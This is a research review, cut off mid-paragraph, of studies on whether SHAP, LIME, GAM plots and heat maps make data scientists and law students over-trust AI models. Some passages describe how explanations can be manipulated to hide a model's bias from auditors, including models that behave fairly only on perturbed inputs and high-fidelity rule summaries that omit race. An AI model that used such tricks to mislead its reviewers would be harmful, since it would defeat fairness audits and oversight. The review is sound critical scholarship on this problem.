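# Evidence on whether explanation tools make expert users overconfident in AI models

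## How explanation tools work and how overconfidence is measured

An explanation tool is software that shows a person why an AI model gave a particular output, or what the model does in general. The most accurate models are often too complex for anyone to read. A model that scores loan applications may add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell from the trees why one applicant got a low score. An explanation lets a loan officer check whether the reasons for a score make sense, and helps a data scientist look for defects before the model goes into use. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the widely used tool SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and justified such work partly by arguing that interpreting a model correctly "engenders appropriate user trust".

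Trust is appropriate only if it goes up for good models and down for bad ones. Experimenters have tested whether seeing an explanation makes a competent person a better judge of a model or only a more confident one. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of what the tools compute and what the experimenters measured.

### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

A developer can make a model explainable by keeping its form simple. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, defines a glass-box model as one that a collection of simple plots describes completely. Most research on such models concerns the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input feature:

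$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, each curve $f_j$ depends on a single feature, and $g$ is a fixed function linking the sum to the predicted quantity, such as a probability. To get a prediction for one person, the software reads the height of the age curve at that person's age, does the same for every other feature, and adds the results. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which describes Microsoft's software package for such models, compares each curve to a lookup table. The paper's GAM predicted income from census data as accurately as LightGBM, a popular model built from many decision trees. Both scored 0.928 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

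Since the plots are the model, they cannot misdescribe it. They can still overwhelm a reader if hundreds of features contribute, and a reader can mistake what a curve shows about the model for a fact about the world.

A post-hoc explanation describes an existing complex model without changing it. SHAP, LIME and heat maps work this way, as do the sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs that researchers use to inspect the internal activity of language models. These explanations can be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's, and faithfulness is how well the explanation describes what the model computes. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because a simplified copy can match nearly all of the model's outputs while computing them differently.

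### SHAP

SHAP divides a single prediction among the input features as numerical credit. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

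where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In plain terms, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each moves the prediction, and averages over every order.

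A model might use two features, A and B, to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Its expected output is 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.4 when only B is known, and 0.8 when both are known. Adding A first raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, a change of 0.3. Adding A second raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, a change of 0.4. A's credit is the average of these two changes, 0.35. B raises the prediction by 0.2 when added first and by 0.3 when added second, so its credit is 0.25. The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between the baseline of 0.2 and the prediction of 0.8.

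Separately, features A and B raise the estimate by 0.3 and 0.2, but together they raise it by 0.6. SHAP splits the extra 0.1, which comes from the combination, evenly between A and B, so its scores don't show that the two features interact. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give an extreme case in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In a model that multiplies together independent features with averages of zero, every feature gets the same credit, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

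The credits also do not show what causes outcomes in the world. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulates a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. The SHAP plot shows that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs. The pattern is useful for prediction, but a manager who read it as causal could wrongly conclude that adding bugs would increase renewals.

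Users also can't tell from the credits whether the data are sound. A large credit for age looks the same whether someone recorded the ages properly or a faulty script filled them in. Kumar and colleagues list questions that data scientists have about a model, including whether it reflects processing errors, spurious correlations or inappropriate bias. They argue that Shapley credits may prompt an investigation of these questions, but that data scientists can't answer any of them directly from the credits.

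This difficulty can mislead fairness audits. Suppose that B in the loan example is a protected characteristic, and that the data contain a third feature, C, which matches B perfectly. If we apply the argument of Kumar and colleagues to the numbers above, counting C as a separate player lowers B's credit from 0.25 to about 0.12. C gets the same 0.12, and A rises to about 0.37. An auditor who watched only B would see its apparent influence fall by about half, even though no borrower's prediction has changed.

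The approximations that make SHAP fast enough to use have a further weakness. Some versions fill in unknown features with values from other people's records, which produces combinations that never occur in reality. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but give harmless outputs on these artificial ones, so the explanation looks fair.

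### LIME and heat maps

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a single prediction by fitting a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour on similar inputs. The software makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records the large model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words or patches to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation consists of the weights in this sum, which apply only to inputs close to the original. If the large model is highly non-linear even for those inputs, there may be no such sum that describes it well.

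The same paper reports an early success in using explanations to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with machine-learning training. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing the patches LIME highlighted in the same pictures. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students answered the same questions twice about the same images, and the experiment had no sound classifier for comparison, so the drop in trust could reflect either better judgement or a general loss of trust.

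A heat map is an image overlay that marks the regions a method identifies as influencing the model. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard way to make one. An image network's late layers contain many small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score for a class, such as "tiger cat", is to each grid. It then adds the grids together, weighted by these sensitivities, and keeps the positive part. In one common type of network, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map easily locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes the same problem for medical images, where a bright patch over a lung does not show a doctor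 what in the patch mattered.

### Trust, reliance and overconfidence

Studies of these tools measure several things that everyday language runs together.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which researchers measure by checking whether people follow a model's advice. Someone short of time may rely on a system they distrust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Higher reported trust after an explanation is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

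Overreliance means following wrong advice, and it is usually measured as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Rejecting right advice is called underreliance. A person who accepts a wrong recommendation may have reached the same answer alone, so most experiments ask for a decision first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It lets researchers calculate how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong (relative self-reliance).

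Overconfidence means being more certain of a model, or of one's understanding of it, than one's accuracy warrants. The cleanest measure is average confidence minus accuracy, so someone who reports being 90% sure on average and is right 76% of the time is overconfident by 14 points. Many studies instead collect confidence on a rating scale, which does not allow this subtraction, and look for confidence that rises while accuracy does not. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that measured confidence and accuracy before any AI help, after the AI's prediction, and again after its explanation. Accuracy started at 37.0%, improved with the prediction, and was 48.8% after the explanation, which brought no further improvement but did raise confidence. Such a rise suggests overconfidence but does not prove it, since people might have been underconfident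 at the start.

Confidence is harder to justify when the answer is wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), mean confidence on wrong predictions rose from 3.46 with no added information to 3.90 with a full set of information and a written explanation, while accuracy did not reliably change. Confidence was about as high among those who got the same information without the written explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanation contributed to the increase.

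### Why accuracy alone can mislead

An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. A user decides 100 yes/no cases with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 85% and 60%. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one.

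| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 76 |

Accuracy rises from 68 to 76, but reporting only this gain would hide that the user now follows wrong advice in 12 cases, up from 8. The user has also become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between the acceptance rates for the two has narrowed from 30 points to 25. Accuracy rose because the user agreed more often with an AI that is usually right, and accepting all of its advice would have scored 80.

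With a weaker AI, the same change in behaviour would reduce accuracy, from 65 to 62.5 if the AI were right on only 50 of the cases. The change would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI were right about 57% of the time.

A similar pattern occurs in real data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more likely to switch to correct advice than feature-based explanations did. People who saw examples were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

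### Three claims and three kinds of expert

Experiments on explanation tools can support three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can claim that explanations made people perform worse only if similar people who used the same model without explanations did better. They also have to say which outcome got worse, since the user in the invented example did worse when the model's advice was wrong but better overall.

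The claim that explanations failed to protect people is weaker than the claim that they caused harm. It requires only that people with explanations handled a bad model, or wrong advice, no better than people without them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. This result counts as a failure to protect but should not be reported as harm, and the study's margin of error leaves room for a modest effect in either direction.

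Whether people misread explanations is a question about understanding, which researchers can test by asking people to describe what a plot shows, without a comparison group or a decision to make. Misreading may lead to bad decisions, but someone can misread a plot and still reject a bad model, or read it correctly and still follow wrong advice.

"Expert" can mean someone skilled in machine learning, knowledgeable about the subject, or skilled with the particular tool. A radiologist who knows lungs well may not know how a network produces a heat map, and a data scientist who builds models every day may not know what a SHAP credit averages over. Direct evidence on experts of any kind is scarce. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and some other experiments replace the real decision with a proxy task such as guessing the model's output. Technical training also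 does not clearly prevent overconfidence. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations.

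## Data scientists reading SHAP and glass-box model plots

Data scientists build models and know how often data contain errors, so they should be hard to mislead with a plot of a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether two widely used explanation tools help data scientists catch the faults they meet at work. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up when building models, then put six such problems into a realistic exercise and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through it.

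Each participant received a notebook, a document that combines code, text and plots. It contained 1994 US census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, plots from one explanation tool, and ten questions. Six of the questions each led towards one of the problems. Six randomly chosen participants used the GAM from Microsoft's InterpretML package, and the other five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The two models were about equally accurate, and everyone got a printed tutorial on their tool.

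### The spike at age 38

A common way to fill in missing values is to use the average. This distorts the data if the values are missing mostly from one group. To imitate such a case, Kaur and colleagues changed the recorded age of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 to 38, the average for the whole data set. They left the ages of lower earners unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sample contains 2,500 high earners and 250 people who are really 38, of whom 80 (32%) are high earners. Changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38 adds roughly 240 people to the 38-year-olds. The data now list about 490 people aged 38, and about 320 of them (65%) are high earners.

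A model trained on such data learns that being 38, rather than 37 or 39, is a strong sign of a high income. In the GAM's plot for age, the curve jumps at 38 and drops back. In the SHAP plot, each dot is a person, with age on the horizontal axis and age's contribution to the prediction on the vertical axis, and the dots at 38 sit above their neighbours. Both plots describe the model accurately, since it does score 38-year-olds higher. But people's earning prospects don't jump at 38 and drop back at 39, so a careful reader would suspect the data, count the recorded ages, and find far too many 38s among the high earners.

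Only four of the 11 participants identified the problem, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on the ages. The result matched the plot, so the participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the match could not show that the ages were correct, because the test and the plot both used the same altered ages.

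### What the 11 participants found and missed

| Problem | Form it took in the exercise | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Data out of date | A question about using the 1994 model on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed separately | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded both as a category and as a number | 3 |
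| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A request for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but that average overstates how well they used the plots. Most of the successes came from two questions about the limits of the exercise: whether a model from 1994 would still work, and whether 20 errors are enough to guide improvements. The researchers had planted the other four problems in the data, and the 11 participants found these 11 times out of a possible 44.

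Redundant features can split importance between them, so each education feature in the loan example may look less important than education really is. Eight of the 11 participants answered questions about both features without mentioning the overlap.

Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. The 5.6 and the 2.5 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't establish overconfidence. A person can understand what the age curve shows about the model without ever asking whether the ages are right. Confidence also varied by question. It averaged below 5 on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, where most participants correctly saw that they could not do what it asked.

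Kaur and colleagues use two terms from older research on automation. Misuse means relying on a tool too heavily, and disuse means relying on it too little. Most participants misused the tools by taking plots at face value instead of investigating what looked odd. Two participants underused them. One complained that the GAM plots were a visualization with no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its numbers, began to doubt earlier answers, and eventually questioned whether SHAP was an interpretability tool at all.

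The tools' reputation also encouraged some people to accept plots they did not understand. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular package showed them for a reason. Average trust on a standard questionnaire hardly moved, from 3.70 before the exercise to 3.90 after it, so the evidence of too much faith in the tools comes from what people did with the plots.

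### What 197 data scientists thought the plots showed

Kaur and colleagues had only 11 participants, so they could describe behaviour but not say how common it was. They then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, fixing their main analyses in advance. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but respondents could not run code and instead saw plots and the results of standard checks.

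Near the end, the survey asked respondents to describe the axes of each plot they had seen. One axis was always a score. For a single prediction, the score is the amount a feature adds to or subtracts from the model's total, in log-odds. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of a high income by about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 40%, or 50% to about 73%. On the plot of overall importance, the score is the average size of these contributions, ignoring their signs. A long bar means that a feature matters, but the plot doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

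Few respondents could explain the plots. Kaur and colleagues graded each description and counted it as superficial if it only repeated the axis title, such as "Shap value".

| Description of the score axis | Plot of a single prediction | Plot of a single feature | Plot of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Superficial | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
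| Not understood | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The survey took about 44 minutes and this part required written answers, so some people who copied out the title may have known more than they typed, but that would not explain the bottom row. On any given plot, around half of the respondents did not understand the axis, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true incomes in the data. Respondents also thought the tools could do things that no such tool could, such as automatically check for social bias.

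GAM users answered more multiple-choice questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. This supports the case for glass-box models, but the two packages also draw their plots differently, and the survey could not separate the effect of plot design from the effect of the method.

Users can also misread a plot by treating a pattern in the model as a fact about the world. One respondent approved of the model because it "correctly" rated widowed people as more likely to have high incomes, and explained that they are more likely to inherit. The plot could not confirm either point. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of published business research that used SHAP or LIME, classes this kind of reading as misuse. It counts any passage that treats SHAP or LIME scores as evidence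 about real outcomes instead of the model's predictions, even if the passage claims only an association.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

About half of the respondents saw manipulated plots. Kaur and colleagues left the model unchanged but rearranged the feature names in the plots of overall importance and of single predictions, so that the features with the least influence appeared to have the most. If respondents judged the model by the content of its explanations, these plots should have worried them.

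Respondents who saw manipulated plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and this drop was larger among GAM users. So people took in some of the content and were not reassured just by seeing a chart. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. They also rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of respondents leaned towards deploying the model, while 18.3% gave a low deployment rating and 14.2% a neutral one.

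Respondents' comments help explain how doubts about the model could leave the deployment ratings unchanged. Most people justified a high rating by intuition and past experience. One said that the performance figures looked good and that, from experience with such figures, the model was worth trying. Others used the plots but fitted a story to them. One respondent, shown manipulated SHAP plots, cited education, private-sector work, marriage and race, and decided that the prediction of a high income made sense. All of these are plausible signs of income in a 1994 census, so the manipulated plots gave this person no obvious reason to question the prediction.

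The survey found no difference in deployment ratings, but with about 100 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small one. Both groups also rated the same faulty model, which contained the spike. Without a sound model for comparison, the survey could not test whether either tool helps people tell a good model from a bad one.

### How far the evidence supports over-trust

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" explanation tools. The survey gives good evidence that data scientists misread the plots, but much weaker evidence that the plots made them trust the model too much, because nobody in either part of the study worked without a tool. The two thirds who leaned towards deployment might have done so without the plots, especially as most gave reasons that had little to do with them. For the same reason, the study cannot show that the tools failed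 to protect people. Four of 11 participants found the spike with a tool, but nobody knows how many would have found it by other means.

Later experiments did include a comparison without explanations. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) used the same census data and found that practitioners answered questions about the data and model less accurately with the tools than without them.

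Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied people who review a model's outputs case by case. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. Each person judged some cases with a SHAP-style explanation and others without one, so differences between people cannot explain the result. The researchers tested eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which make different assumptions about features whose values are unknown. None improved participants' accuracy, but the explanations increased their confidence.

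That pattern is closer to overconfidence than anything in the 2020 study, though confidence ratings on a three-step scale (weak, moderate, strong) can't be compared directly with accuracy. The tasks also differed. One was to decide whether a payment was fraudulent, and the other was to find a spike in the training data. A tool might fail at one and help with the other.

Two results in the 2020 survey seem to count against over-trust, though the first is limited evidence. Respondents who felt more confident that they understood the plots also read them more accurately (r = 0.49), but the accuracy questions tested only whether people could read what a plot displayed, such as which feature ranked third, and not whether they could judge the data behind it. The correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of confidence, so the whole group could be overconfident even though its better readers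 tended to be more confident. Part of the correlation may come from the choice of tool, since GAM users were both more accurate and more confident than SHAP users.

Respondents who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and the links between experience and doubt are weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Some respondents went against the trend. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at manipulated plots and reported no red flags.

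### A repeat of the study at a bank

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the hands-on exercise with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. Half used SHAP and half used a GAM. Baghele replaced the census data with data on home-equity credit because the census data are a standard teaching example and he worried that participants would recognise the changes from memory. The model predicted whether applicants would repay within two years.

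Baghele planted a close copy of the original study's age spike. For 10% of the good borrowers, he replaced the average number of months their accounts had been on file with the overall average, 78. Nine of the ten participants noticed the resulting jump, compared with four of the 11 in the original study. One SHAP user read the plot as a data scientist should, proposing to remove the affected records and refit the model because the odd section might be what made the feature look so important.

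The bank's data scientists did no better on the other planted faults. Besides the spike, both studies included duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary categories. Participants at the bank found these faults four times out of a possible 30, compared with seven out of 33 at the technology company. A spike is visible on a plot, but two features that share the same information, or three names for one category, look like ordinary entries in a chart, so people have to think of the possibility before they can see it.

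The bank's spike may also have been easier to question because the feature was less familiar. Most people have ideas about age and income, so they can more easily invent a reason why people earn well at 38 than explain a spike at 78 months on file. Baghele similarly suggests that familiar features would have produced more misuse and disuse, but he did not test this. The participants also answered aloud with the researcher present, which may have prompted more comments than working alone would have.

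The bank's data scientists were far less willing to deploy the model, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7. Their reasons included low accuracy, no information about how the features correlated, and explanations they did not fully understand. Several wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the patterns made sense. Nobody cited the popularity of the tools as a reason to believe them. Since the models and data differed from those in the earlier study, the low rating may reflect a less accurate model as much as more careful participants. Still, the result shows that data scientists can use these plots for an hour and remain unwilling to deploy the model.

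Baghele reports disuse in five participants and misuse in three, whereas Kaur and colleagues found mostly misuse. Much of this difference comes from how they define the two terms. A GAM user at the bank said that the feature's effect made sense, wondered why the curve jumped, and then gave the highest ratings for both understanding and reasonableness. Baghele counts this as disuse because the participant noticed the problem and did not pursue it. Yet the response closely resembles the "makes sense" comment about age 38, which Kaur and colleagues count as misuse. In both cases, a data scientist saw something odd, could not explain it, and moved on. Only Baghele coded the interviews, because the bank's data were confidential, so nobody checked how he separated disuse from misuse.

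The count of nine out of ten therefore includes people who noticed a problem but did not investigate it. Reading a spike in the plot correctly does not help fix the faulty model if the data scientist doesn't follow it up.

### Experts and novices with SHAP

The 2020 survey suggested that experience makes people more careful. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked at this directly in *From Curiosity to Caution* by watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP. The model, also built from many decision trees, predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Participants thought aloud while exploring the data, the model and the SHAP plots, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

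Novices based their understanding mainly on SHAP. They moved quickly from the data to the plots, studied the colours and axes closely, and went back to the same plots before answering. Many treated the output as the truth about the data and did not check it another way. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and used that memory to judge a single prediction. In the data, women were more likely to survive, and another novice read this correctly from the plots.

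Experts started from the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses. They typically studied one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many preferred to write their own code, and several objected that they could not tell how SHAP calculated its values. One pointed out that the values might depend on the settings of the underlying trees, so small changes could produce a different explanation. Experts still liked the denser plots, which let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions, and they distrusted the simple bar charts that novices preferred.

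Despite their caution, the experts scored lower than the novices, answering 74.2% of the questions correctly compared with 80.9%. Average confidence was similar, at 6.1 out of 7 for experts and 5.95 for novices. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to working style, since the novices had inspected the plots thoroughly and could recall them. This is plausible because many of the questions were about reading SHAP plots, but the study did not test it.

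The gap between novices and experts may be due to chance. It amounts to two thirds of one question, and scores within each group varied by about 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from novices being 21 points better to experts being 8 points better. These results cannot show that novices do better with SHAP, but they make it unlikely that experts have a very large advantage on questions of this kind, at least among people like these participants.

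It is also uncertain how well the labels "expert" and "novice" fit the participants. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, and the experts had held their jobs for an average of 23 months. Naqvi and colleagues sorted people with a test of AI knowledge, using a score of 67% or more as the threshold for an expert, and then adjusted the groups after interviews. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above that threshold, and one of the 12 experts had scored only 45%. The interviews may well have been a better guide than the test, because an earlier round of recruitment had brought in people with high scores who turned out to know little and to be using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round. Even so, the study compares early-career people whom the researchers judged more or less proficient, so it provides little evidence about data scientists with ten or twenty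 years of practice.

A sample this small is better suited to showing how people go wrong than how often. In the most useful example, several experts saw signs in some of the plots that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, and took them as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that the plots had helped to reveal it. An expert who sets the plots aside at that point leaves the fault uncorrected, as did the data scientists who accepted the spike at 38.

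## Law students shown a misleading explanation of a biased bail model

Data scientists could have caught the spike at age 38 because it was visible in the plots. Some explanations omit a model's fault, so even a careful reader can't detect the fault from them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how law students judge a biased model when the explanation leaves out the features that make it biased.

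The model was meant to help judges decide whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records on about 32,000 people whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each person. They asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender topped the list of features to ignore, while previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court topped the list of features to use.

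The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It was right in about 83% of the cases held back for testing. They made it a list of readable if-then rules so that they could show it to some participants and check that those who knew how it worked would reject it. One rule classed an African American man who did not pay rent as risky.

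They also prepared three explanations, each a simpler-looking set of rules that gave nearly the same outputs as the model. The most persuasive one classed a defendant charged with a felony as risky if they had missed a court date before and had at least one earlier arrest. It did not mention race or gender.

Of the 47 students, 41 each saw one randomly chosen version and answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

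| What the student saw | Match with the model's outputs | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation naming race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation naming none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation naming jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Their answers depended mainly on whether what they read mentioned race and gender, and their written reasons support this. The explanation that mentioned race and gender was partly wrong, since it also listed jail terms and missed court dates, which the model ignored. But it revealed what the students most objected to, and those who read it rejected the model about as often as those who saw the real rules.

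### Why a 98% match can hide the use of race

On a test set of about 8,000 defendants, the explanation that exposed the use of race disagreed with the model on roughly 90, and the one that persuaded 88% of students to trust the model disagreed on roughly 145. Anyone choosing between the two by fidelity, the share of outputs that match the model's, would see a difference of less than one percentage point.

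Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity is no safeguard, using a case with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always have the same value. People accept the use of $x_1$ but object to $x_2$. The model $B$ uses only $x_2$, and the explanation $E$ uses only $x_1$:

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

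Since $x_1$ equals $x_2$ for everyone in the data, $E$ and $B$ always agree there, and fidelity is 100%. Yet $E$ uses a feature that the model never uses and omits the only one it does. They would disagree only in cases missing from the data. For example, if $x_1$ were 1 and $x_2$ were −1, $E$ would predict 1 and $B$ would output 0.

A misleading explanation can substitute an acceptable feature for an objectionable one even if the two are not identical, as real features rarely are. Suppose that a model labels everyone in one racial group as risky, and that postcode alone identifies a person's group correctly 98% of the time. An explanation that mentions only postcode can then match the model in 98% of cases. Several features together can also predict race accurately when none of them could alone. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove more generally that a misleading explanation with high fidelity exists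 if the acceptable features can almost reconstruct the objectionable ones and a readable set of rules can capture the result.

Such an explanation can summarize almost perfectly whom the model calls risky, yet mislead a reader who takes it for a list of the features the model uses. Testing whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses, requires changing one feature while holding the others fixed and checking whether the output changes. Even tools that alter inputs can be manipulated. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to hide a model's bias from both tools.

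### How much 41 students can show

Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give group sizes, but the percentages suggest about ten people per group. The percentages fit 1 of 11 students for the model itself, 1 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the next two rows of the table, and 8 of 9 for the last. With those numbers, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows less than once in 1,000 repetitions. The effect of hiding race and gender is therefore hard to dismiss, even though the study is small.

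The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper's headline figure, that the misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely, depends on the one student who accepted the real model. If two of the 11 had accepted it, the figure would have been 4.9. The difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people, so the study provides little evidence that naming welcome features increased trust beyond the effect of leaving out unwelcome ones.

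The participants were students, not judges, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. Sixteen of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 claimed at least some familiarity. A judge might be quicker to suspect that other features were standing in for race, or might be too busy to ask. The question may also have encouraged a yes by describing the explanation as the product of state-of-the-art machine learning. On the other hand, the earlier survey had asked these same students which features a model should ignore, which may have made them look more carefully for race and gender.

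Every student was warned beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The warning didn't stop most students from trusting the model when the explanation left out race and gender. But the study had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning had a small effect or none.

The results support a claim of harm only relative to seeing the model itself. No group judged the model without an explanation, so it is unknown whether the misleading rules were worse than no explanation. The study also lacked a sound model for comparison. A model that relied on jail terms and missed court dates could have come with the same explanation, and students could not have told the two apart. The 88% therefore reflects the explanation students were given more than how badly they read it. A yes/no answer also does not show how sure a student was, so the study measured misplaced trust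 but not overconfidence.

### Accurate explanations that hide a bias

A company can hide a model's bias without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have got the loan with twice the income, or if they belonged to a different demographic group. The lender could give only the first explanation, which is true but doesn't reveal the discrimination.

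Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the effect of accurate but irrelevant information on 83 online participants. The study's model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. Participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores.

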